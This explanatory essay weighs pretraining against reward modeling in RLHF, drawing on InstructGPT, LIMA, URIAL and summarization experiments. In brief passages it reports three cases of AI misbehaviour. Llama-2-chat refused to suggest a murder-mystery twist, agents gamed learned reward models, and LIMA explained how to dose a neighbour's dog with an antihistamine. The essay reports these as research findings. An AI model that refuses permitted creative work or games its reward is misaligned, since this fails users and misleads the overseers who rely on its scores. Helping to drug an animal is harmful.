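# Whether pretraining or reward modeling did most of the work in RLHF

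## How RLHF works and what reward modeling was expected to contribute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward a goal that people can recognize but find hard to write down. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and pick the better one. A second neural network learns to predict their picks, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that this network predicts people would prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of the method in 2017, on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI began applying it to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous in late 2022.

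The agents of 2017 started with random weights, so whatever skill they ended up with came from that training. A language model, by contrast, is pretrained on an enormous body of text before anyone collects human comparisons, and it can already write fluent prose and translate, though not always on request. People therefore disagree about how much of what makes an assistant good comes from the feedback and how much was already there after pretraining.

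### One prompt from start to finish

The standard example of the pipeline is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) includes a few prompts with each model version's response. One prompt defines the word "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses it.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model gains general knowledge from huge quantities of varied material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model. When asked to use "serendipity" in a sentence, GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, produced a new and wrong definition of the word, followed by the instruction to use it in a sentence, and then did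 the same thing twice more. This is a sensible prediction of text, since a page with one vocabulary exercise probably has several. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained a similar case the same way in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get a discussion of gravity and relativity, because GPT-3 is predicting what a random web page would contain.

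The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. One of about 40 contract labelers wrote a demonstration of the kind of answer OpenAI wanted, a single sentence in which running into Margaret, and so meeting Tom, was "a fortunate stroke of serendipity." OpenAI collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to predict them token by token, with the same kind of objective as in pretraining. The resulting SFT model mostly answers requests, whereas the base model would have continued their text.

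Next, the labelers ranked model responses instead of writing their own, with between four and nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts. With the serendipity prompt, one response might use the word correctly, another might use it to mean any kind of luck, and a third might only define it. A ranking of four responses yields six preference comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Any two labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer to imitate.

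The comparisons train the reward model. OpenAI took an SFT model with 6 billion parameters, removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. To connect that number to human choices, researchers use a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then the probability that a person prefers A is

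P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the correct sentence scores 1.5 and the sloppy one 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that a labeler will pick the correct sentence 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts the result of a chess game in much the same way. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. OpenAI set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

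Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices more probable under the formula. If the labeler picked the correct sentence, the 73% prediction was already decent, so training pushes the scores only slightly further apart. If the labeler picked the sloppy one, training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strongly. After training, the reward model predicted the choices of labelers in its training data with 72% accuracy and those of other labelers with 70% accuracy, which is about as well as one labeler predicts another.

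In the last stage the language model becomes a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever produces the actions. OpenAI gave it 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximize is

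average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reward term trains the policy toward responses that the reward model predicts people will like. The KL term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, here the SFT model, so that it stays near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are informative.

KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's own responses. If the SFT model gives a certain response once in a hundred tries and the policy gives it once in ten, the ratio is ten and its logarithm is 2.3 nats. With β at 0.1, that response loses 0.23 points of reward. OpenAI's final recipe also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into this stage, because the policy got worse at several academic benchmarks without it.

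The finished InstructGPT answered the serendipity prompt by restating the definition and then telling a story about a woman who was looking for work and stumbled on a marketing job she loved. The story uses the word correctly, but the answer is longer than the request called for, and the labeler's own sentence is arguably better. One sample proves little, but it illustrates that this stage does not train the policy to reproduce the demonstration. Over the whole test set, labelers preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

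Two variants of RLHF's last stages help separate the contributions of its parts. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It samples n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so any improvement comes from choosing among responses the language model could already write. (Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes a related method, rejection sampling, which uses the highest-scoring responses as new fine-tuning data.) Direct preference training, best known in the form of direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the human comparisons in one step. Where DPO matches the full pipeline, the separate reward model deserves less of the credit, though the human comparisons still deserve theirs.

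### The bet on reward modeling

RLHF's reward model and reinforcement learning come from a research program that had no pretrained language model to work with. Its founding paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), starts with the problem of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody can write a formula, in terms of the robot's sensor readings, that is high exactly when the egg is well scrambled. A robot trained on a rough formula may score well while scrambling the egg badly. Imitation requires someone who can demonstrate the task, and no human can show a machine with many joints and a very non-human body how to move. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people "can only *recognize* the desired behavior," and one that non-experts could use without spending much time.

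The last requirement is why Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model. Deep reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to watch and reward directly. A reward model generalizes from the clips a person has judged to clips nobody has seen, so the agent can practice without waiting for a person to judge each action. In their experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and they estimated that the learned reward cut the need for human interaction by roughly a factor of a thousand.

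*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, reported that agents gamed the reward model when human feedback stopped too early. The agent kept reaching situations that no one had judged, where the predicted reward could be far too high.

A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), by a group mostly at DeepMind, turned the method into a general proposal for aligning AI. It split the problem into learning what to achieve, through the reward model, and learning how to achieve it, through reinforcement learning. The proposal depends on two assumptions, and much of the later dispute is about them.

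One assumption behind reward modeling is that a model can learn a user's intentions to "a sufficiently high accuracy." The argument is that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning had already captured concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

The other assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They give the example of peer review, where writing an excellent paper takes expertise and brilliance but judging one is often much easier. They also draw an analogy with computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They concede that the assumption fails for some tasks. Judging a yes-or-no answer is no easier than giving one, though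 an explanation of the answer is usually easier to judge than to write.

If evaluating a solution is easier than producing one, reward modeling can train a model to surpass its teachers, which imitation isn't designed to do. The model can find solutions its teachers would never have thought of, as long as they can recognize a good one. Leike and colleagues make this point through credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a result. People have to solve this problem before they can demonstrate a task, but if they only judge results, they can leave it to the agent. Leike and colleagues also proposed recursive reward modeling for work too difficult to judge unaided, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help a person evaluate the next agent. For example, a person training an agent to write a fantasy novel could have other agents summarize the plot and check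 the characters' development.

The case for reward modeling in 2017 and 2018 was that people can recognize good behavior they cannot demonstrate, that judging behavior is easier than producing it, and that a learned reward lets a small amount of human judgment guide a large amount of training. Leike and colleagues cautioned that success was not guaranteed, called reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling," and set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow.

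In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested that alignment might be easier for agents that already had high-level concepts such as fairness, cooperation and a theory of other minds, because conveying a reward in terms of those concepts could take much less effort than teaching them from scratch. They raised this only as a possibility, and imagined that agents would learn the concepts by becoming effective at broad real-world tasks. Pretraining on text is another way to learn them. If it does supply them, their suggestion implies that a model would have much less left to learn from feedback.

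Pretraining also deserves some of the credit for the reward model, which is itself a pretrained network. Liu and colleagues describe it, in simplified form, as a weighted sum of features that the language model already computes (12,288 of them in the largest GPT-3). Fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. In practice engineers retrain the whole network, but the simplified version helps explain how rankings on 33,000 prompts could be enough to predict human preferences across stories, summaries and trivia questions.

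### What "most of the work" could mean

People who compare the stages' contributions often have different quantities in mind, and the easiest to look up is compute. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the final reinforcement learning, so the two later stages together used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues from such figures that the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because training with under 2% of pretraining's compute and data has a limited ability to teach new ones. That is plausible, but using little compute doesn't by itself show that the later stages had little effect.

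Reinforcement learning's share of compute has also grown a good deal since then. According to figures in the RLHF Book, DeepSeek spent about 5% as much computing time on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1 as on pretraining the base model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) audited a training pipeline in which reinforcement learning used 17% of all compute, excluding offline data generation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that the most efficient share for reinforcement learning in small models rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. But much of this growth comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't need a model of human preferences because a program checks the answers to math or coding problems. These figures are therefore poor evidence about reward modeling in particular.

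Another approach is to remove a stage and see how much worse the result is. Without pretraining there would be no assistant, since 13,000 demonstrations cannot teach a random network English. Without the reward model and reinforcement learning, the SFT model would remain. It is a usable assistant, although labelers preferred InstructGPT to it 73% of the time. By this test pretraining matters far more, but the test favors any stage that the others depend on.

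Testing how well a simpler substitute could replace a stage may be a fairer way to judge that stage's contribution. Two InstructGPT researchers spent an hour each looking for a text prefix that would make GPT-3 better at following instructions. When GPT-3 was given the best prefix, labelers' preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%, so prompting recovered a meaningful part of the gain from fine-tuning. The researchers picked that prefix using the reward model, so the substitute still relied partly on human feedback. Increasing model size was a much worse substitute, since labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

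The last quantity is information, and one comparison carries at most one bit. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback. A ranking of nine responses holds at most 18.5 bits, so InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings hold at most about 77 kilobytes. Pretraining text is many orders of magnitude larger. But counting bits doesn't measure their effect, and a few bits can matter a lot if they determine which of two very different things a capable system does.

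A further difficulty for all of these measures is that the stages may multiply each other's effects. Suppose a reply is useful only if the model has the necessary facts and responds to the request instead of continuing it. Suppose also that weak pretraining supplies the facts for 10% of requests and strong pretraining for 80%, and that the model responds properly 10% of the time without feedback training and 90% with it. If having the facts and responding properly are independent, the share of useful replies is the product of their rates.

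| | Without feedback training | With feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pretraining | 1% | 9% |
| Strong pretraining | 8% | 72% |

Going from the worst case to the best gains 71 points. If strong pretraining comes first, it adds 7 points and feedback adds the other 64. If feedback comes first, it adds 8 and pretraining adds 63. In either order, the second improvement accounts for about nine-tenths of the gain. Removing one stage from the finished system doesn't settle the split either, because removing either one loses more than 60 of the system's 72 points, and the two losses add up to far more than the whole. Averaging over the two orders gives each stage about half the credit, but that result comes from the decision to average. The effects of real training will not multiply this neatly, but any strong dependence between the stages causes the same problem. Because pretraining always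 comes first in practice, comparing a base model with its assistant will tend to overstate the contribution of feedback.

There are three positions on this question. The first is that pretraining did nearly everything and feedback only selected a style, a claim that the 2023 paper *LIMA* made more precise as the "superficial alignment hypothesis." The second is that the learned reward added something that imitation could not. Its defenders can cite OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only by supervised learning. The third is that the stages do different jobs, so their contributions should not be treated as shares of a single total. Lambert, for example, compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, which sets most of the car's potential, and later training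 to the season of engineering that brings out that potential.

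## The view that pretraining did most of the work

Base models often fail at requests they have the knowledge to answer. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 a short Python function and asked what one of its lists was for, and GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing any. When they tried repeatedly, about half of its responses answered the question. InstructGPT answered in ordinary prose, though not quite correctly. When asked for a story in French about a time-traveling frog, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 only produced more story prompts. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate a point, but the point is fair. Code and non-English text made up a tiny part of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, so it must have learned nearly all its Python and French in pretraining.

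*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) gave this idea its standard form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." Alignment here means all the later training that makes a base model into an assistant, both SFT and RLHF. A base model has learned to continue many kinds of text, including forum arguments, exam papers, lists of similar questions, and patient, well-organized answers. If the hypothesis is right, later training mainly makes the model produce the last kind.

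Zhou and colleagues drew a testable prediction: if alignment mostly teaches a style, a "rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model sufficiently. They did not define what counts as sufficient, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that "knowledge" and "capabilities" are just as imprecise. A poor assistant trained on a thousand examples would count against the hypothesis, but even if the assistant were decent, RLHF might still add something that the examples did not.

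### The argument from scale

OpenAI had earlier argued that InstructGPT's later training could teach the model little that was new, because it was under 2% of the scale of pretraining. LIMA's fine-tuning was far smaller relative to pretraining. It used about 750,000 tokens, while the underlying LLaMA model had learned from more than a trillion, so there was less than one token of fine-tuning data for every million tokens of pretraining text.

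A small training stage can still change a model drastically. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which SFT on a collection of language tasks cut a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on a reasoning benchmark from 36.9 to 2.8. However, it seems much easier to damage an ability, or block access to it, than to build one, so the argument from scale is good evidence that later training adds little knowledge. It is not good evidence that later training hardly affects how a model uses what it knows.

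### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. They took 400 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it.

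They then gave 300 new prompts to the resulting model, also named LIMA, and to several other assistants. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same prompt and chose the better one, or marked neither as significantly better.

| Compared with | LIMA preferred or tied | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% | 35% |

The DaVinci003 result is the most striking because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with GPT-4 as the judge, the pattern was much the same, and GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. They also read 50 of LIMA's answers and judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements, including 25 that were excellent. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, such as a request for a stand-up routine, they rated 45% of the answers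 excellent and 20% as failures.

The percentages in the middle column count every tie in LIMA's favor. Against Claude, the crowd workers preferred LIMA's answer 24% of the time and called 22% of comparisons a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, LIMA scores 35%, a clear loss. LIMA still leads DaVinci003 under this scoring, since it won more of those comparisons than it lost.

A larger difficulty is that these models don't share a base model. LIMA might have beaten DaVinci003 because RLHF adds little, or because the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA was a better starting point than OpenAI's base model. The Claude model in this test, which Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI, easily beat LIMA despite having only 52 billion parameters. But its pretraining was different too, so its win can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The only competitor built on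 the same LLaMA model was a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA beat it after fine-tuning on 1,000. This fairly compares two sets of demonstrations, but neither model had any RLHF. Isolating the effect of RLHF would require applying it to LIMA and comparing the result with the original.

Zhou and colleagues also ran no standard benchmarks. Human judgments are sensible for evaluating an assistant, but they are indirect evidence of where its knowledge came from, because people may prefer a well-presented answer to a better-informed one.

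The safety results are weaker still. Only 13 of the training examples showed how to decline a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of safe responses could easily be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, and Zhou and colleagues did not report how the other assistants did on the same prompts. Still, if RLHF's main benefit is to make good behavior reliable, a comparison of average answers will miss much of it. Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response.

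### How few examples, and which ones

If fine-tuning taught a model new knowledge, more examples should keep helping. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They sampled five responses to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade them for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The grades stayed flat as they increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold.

The choice of examples mattered more. The model scored about half a point higher when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than on 2,000 unfiltered ones. It also did better with Stack Exchange, where the questions are varied, than with wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. Zhou and colleagues presented this as evidence that diverse prompts help, but acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways.

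A test of conversation gave the hypothesis its most vivid support. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, yet it could hold a conversation to some extent, with 45.2% of its replies rated excellent and 15 failures in 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then trained a new version with 30 dialogues added. Excellent replies rose to 76.1%, and failures fell to 1 in 46 turns. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it is much more likely that they taught it that people wanted a conversation. The result comes from only ten test chats, however.

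Later work supports LIMA's finding that a thousand examples can be enough, but casts doubt on the need to handpick them for quality. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used the 1,000 longest examples from Alpaca's 52,000. With GPT-4 as judge, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on them beat one trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%. It beat a model trained on all 52,000 by 72.4% to 15.2%. The result also raises the possibility that judges are rewarding length. If so, the flat grades in LIMA's scaling test may be weak evidence about whether the model was still learning.

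LIMA's data also reflected human preferences. Zhou and colleagues took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange and the top answer to each, provided that users had given the answer a score of at least 10. They also chose from among the most upvoted posts on Reddit. These votes are human judgments about which text is better, much like the judgments used to train a reward model, except that here they were used to select examples to imitate. LIMA is good evidence that a usable assistant doesn't need a reward model, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need people's comparisons.

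*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) extends the hypothesis from style to reasoning. It reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 worked examples brought the model s1-32B level with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and it concludes that the examples taught the model to write out reasoning it could already do. On this account, no amount of later training can elicit a capability that pretraining didn't supply. If the ability is already there, making the model think for longer or shorter should change its performance without further training, and a crude method of doing so did have that effect. This result fits the claim that much of the reasoning ability was latent. The claim that later training can't add capabilities is much stronger. Even if a thousand examples can bring out an existing ability, a long course of reinforcement learning might still create a new one.

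### Exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides a more direct test of the hypothesis by comparing the model's exam scores before and after RLHF. The comparison covers the multiple-choice sections of exams ranging from Advanced Placement tests to sommelier certification. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities "appear to stem primarily from the pre-training process."

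Scores on some exams changed much more than the average, but most of these large changes are probably noise. After RLHF, the score on the AMC 12, a high-school mathematics contest, rose from 20% to 32%, and the score on AP Microeconomics fell from 90% to 76.7%. The contest has 25 questions and the economics section has 30, so the changes were a gain of three questions and a loss of four. On a medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions, where luck matters less, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%.

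Because both scores come from versions of one model, this comparison avoids LIMA's biggest problem. But it favors the base model in one respect, because OpenAI began each exam with sample questions and model explanations, which show a base model exactly what format to use. This is appropriate for the narrow question of where the knowledge came from, since it removes the difference in format and leaves only the difference in knowledge. But it also means the test doesn't measure whether a model can find the right format unprompted, which is the main thing the hypothesis credits to alignment. OpenAI also did not compare the two versions on essays and other free-response questions, where an answer's organization and relevance affect the grade.

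Two other findings in the report fit the hypothesis less well. One is from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with wrong answers that are tempting because people often repeat them, such as that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it did much better than GPT-3.5. (OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained any of the questions.) Presumably the pretraining data contained both the proverb and the facts about dogs, so RLHF could change which one the model gave as an answer without teaching it anything new about dogs. If a preference for truth over popularity counts as a "format," the result is consistent with the hypothesis, but "format" then includes much of what people want from an assistant.

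The other finding concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Answers to which a well-calibrated model assigns 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. This effect is harmful, but it is more than a change of tone.

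### Comparing a base model and its assistant token by token

Lin and colleagues looked for the effects of alignment in individual tokens. They started with the base model Llama-2-7b and with Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained from it using both SFT and RLHF. The procedure has four steps.

1. Give a question to the chat model and record its answer, taking the most probable token at every position.
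2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the question and the chat model's answer up to that point.
3. Rank every possible next token by the probability the base model assigns to it.
4. Find the rank of the token that the chat model actually wrote.

Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the chat model's token ranks first in the base model's ranking, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks fourth or lower. Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. They put the shifted share at 5 to 7% across three pairs of models, and at 5 to 8% in their conclusion.

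The tokens at shifted positions mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank," "However," "sorry" and the start of "Remember." Tokens that carried information were mostly at unshifted positions. In an answer about a breed of dog, for example, the base model's first choice matched the chat model's for the word "Chihuahua" and for the details of the dog's size. The two models also differed less as an answer went on. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice had an average rank better than fifth among the base model's predictions.

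These figures overstate how similar the two models' own answers would be, because the base model predicts each token from the chat model's preceding text. Suppose someone asks for help with something dangerous and the chat model writes "I'm sorry, but I cannot." Given those words, the base model predicts nearly all of the polite refusal that follows. The figures would then show near-total agreement, even though the base model, writing its own answer, might have started with "First" and gone on to give instructions.

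A base model can agree with a chat model on most tokens and still be very unlikely to write the same answer. In an answer of 250 tokens, a 7.8% rate of shifted tokens gives about 20 shifted positions. At each one, at least three other tokens are at least as likely under the base model as the one the chat model wrote, so the chat model's token has a probability of at most 25%. The base model's probability of writing the whole answer is the product of its probabilities at every position, so it is at most one in 4^20, or about one in a trillion. This applies only to the exact wording, and the base model could give an equally good answer in other words.

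This analysis also cannot separate the reward model's contribution from that of imitation. The assistants in the other two pairs that Lin and colleagues studied, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had SFT but no RLHF. The share of tokens that shifted was similarly low for all three pairs, and many of the same tokens shifted. Either RLHF did little that SFT doesn't also do, or it did something that counting shifted tokens cannot detect.

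### Prompting in place of training

Because the differences are concentrated near the start of an answer, a base model may mainly need initial guidance, which a prompt might provide without further training. Lin and colleagues built such a prompt, URIAL, from a general description of a helpful and honest assistant and three sample exchanges. In one exchange, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the sample answer expresses sympathy, declines to help and suggests going to the authorities. In another, the answer is a numbered list explaining how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every question.

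They tested it on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 graded 800 of the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the 200 answers to harmful or adversarial requests for safety. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Base model, plain prompt | Base model, URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
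| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

The result for the 70-billion-parameter model is some of the best evidence for the pretraining view, because both versions share a base model and one of them went through full RLHF. Prompting also avoided some side effects of training. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral with URIAL correctly gave the new name, while Mistral-Instruct answered that it had not changed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

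URIAL's lead over RLHF is small, though, and depends on the test. Lin and colleagues found URIAL slightly more helpful than the chat model at the 7-billion-parameter size of Llama 2. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested the same size of model on open-ended and controversial questions. On the controversial questions, GPT-4 rated URIAL's helpfulness at 4.00, against 4.78 for the chat model, and its depth at 3.18, against 4.48. Lin and colleagues also don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, which they think may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act in an environment. Their base models with URIAL were weaker than OpenAI's models in coding and mathematics.

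The prompt also drew on RLHF-trained assistants. Lin and colleagues noticed that people often disliked the answers produced with ordinary examples, even when those answers had no factual errors, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote in a more structured and engaging way. So they rewrote their examples in a similar style, with numbered lists and a friendly summary. They suggest that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists probably came from its reward model. They also took the description of the assistant from Llama-2-chat's own prompt. URIAL therefore shows that a base model can adopt the style of an RLHF-trained assistant from three examples, but not that anyone would have known which style to ask for without the feedback that shaped those assistants.

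### Recovering an assistant's answers from its base model

Lake and colleagues asked whether an assistant's answers contain anything that its base model couldn't have written, which is a more specific question than whether a prompted base model is about as good as the assistant. They argue that it is reasonable to say a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently bring it out. The prompt must do so consistently because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so by a looser standard it would have every capacity.

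They first compared how the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version answered the same questions. Asked what medicine to take for a cold, the base model recommended acetaminophen in one sample and a hot bath in another, warned against antibiotics in a third, and produced a block of computer-readable data about pills in a fourth. The chat model's single answer was longer and covered most of the useful points from all four. What it left out of the base model's answers was usually unhelpful. On controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model tended to present both sides. These results support the pretraining view as far as information is concerned. They also show that alignment did more than add polite phrases, since an answer that combines the useful points and leaves out the unhelpful ones is better than any of the separate samples.

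Next, Lake and colleagues tried to make the Llama 2 and Mistral base models reproduce their assistants' answers. They measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of word stems the answers share by the number that appear in either. An assistant rarely answers the same question identically twice, so they used the similarity between its own answers as the target. With the best prompt, the Llama 2 base model's answers to 50 open-ended questions had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's, against a target of 0.34. On 434 controversial questions, the similarity was 0.31 and the target was 0.36. GPT-4 also compared 30 pairs of answers from each set, giving 2 points when both content and format matched and 1 when only the content did. The average was 1.73 for the open-ended questions and 1.40 for the controversial ones.

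The base models came very close, but the best prompt gave them a lot of help. It included three example questions with the chat model's answers, plus a GPT-4-written summary of the chat model's answer to the question being asked. Prompts without such a summary did less well. Lake and colleagues also looked for some samples that resembled the assistant's answer, and expected even a well-prompted base model to vary more than an assistant does. They studied only models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and left out coding, summarization and rewriting tasks.

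The experiment is therefore good evidence that a base model can write nearly everything its assistant writes, at least for this kind of question. But anyone given a summary of a good answer already knows what is worth including. An assistant has to decide that without a summary, and the human comparisons and the reward model are supposed to train it to do so.

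## The view that the reward model added what imitation could not

Defenders of reward modeling think that much of the difference between an assistant and a base model is skill at choosing what to include in an answer, and that imitation is a poor way to learn that skill.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give three reasons why imitation falls short. SFT raises the probability of the demonstrator's exact words, so it treats a made-up fact and a different synonym as the same sort of error. It also trains the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones. And in training the model only continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers. Comparisons avoid these problems, at least in principle, because a labeler looking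 at two finished outputs can mark down the made-up fact, ignore the synonym and judge text the model produced itself.

To test this, researchers need to start from the same pretrained model and vary only the later training. LIMA's comparison with commercial assistants didn't do that, but several other experiments have.

### Summarizing Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary. The task was to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens for someone who could not read the post. They took pretrained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and made three summarizers from each. The first was the pretrained model itself, prompted with sample posts and good summaries. The second was an SFT model, which learned to predict the Reddit authors' summaries. They made the third, an RLHF policy, by training the SFT model with PPO against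 a reward model that had learned from about 65,000 comparisons.

In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. The larger SFT model's summary mentioned the girl, the beach and the request for advice. The RLHF policy's summary was only slightly longer. It left out how he knew the girl but mentioned that this was his first date, that they would cycle and that he was nervous.

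Labelers compared the models' summaries with the ones the Reddit authors had written, so a score of 50% would mean the two were equally good. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy scored about 70%. When labelers instead rated summaries from 1 to 7, 45% of that policy's summaries got a 7, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit authors.

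Stiennon and colleagues then tested the same models on news articles without further training. The table gives the average quality score on a scale of 1 to 7, with the average length in characters in parentheses.

| Later training | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 4.11 (141) | 4.60 (142) |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 4.26 (138) | 4.41 (127) |
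| SFT, then RLHF, on Reddit posts | 4.86 (166) | 5.25 (175) |

SFT hardly helped on news, and at the larger size it did worse than the pretrained model alone. This is partly because the pretrained models had sample news summaries in their prompts and the SFT models did not. The RLHF policies had no sample summaries either, but still scored much higher. At both sizes, RLHF added more to the score than making the model five times larger did. Since the pretrained model is the same in every row of a column, differences in pretraining can't explain the gain.

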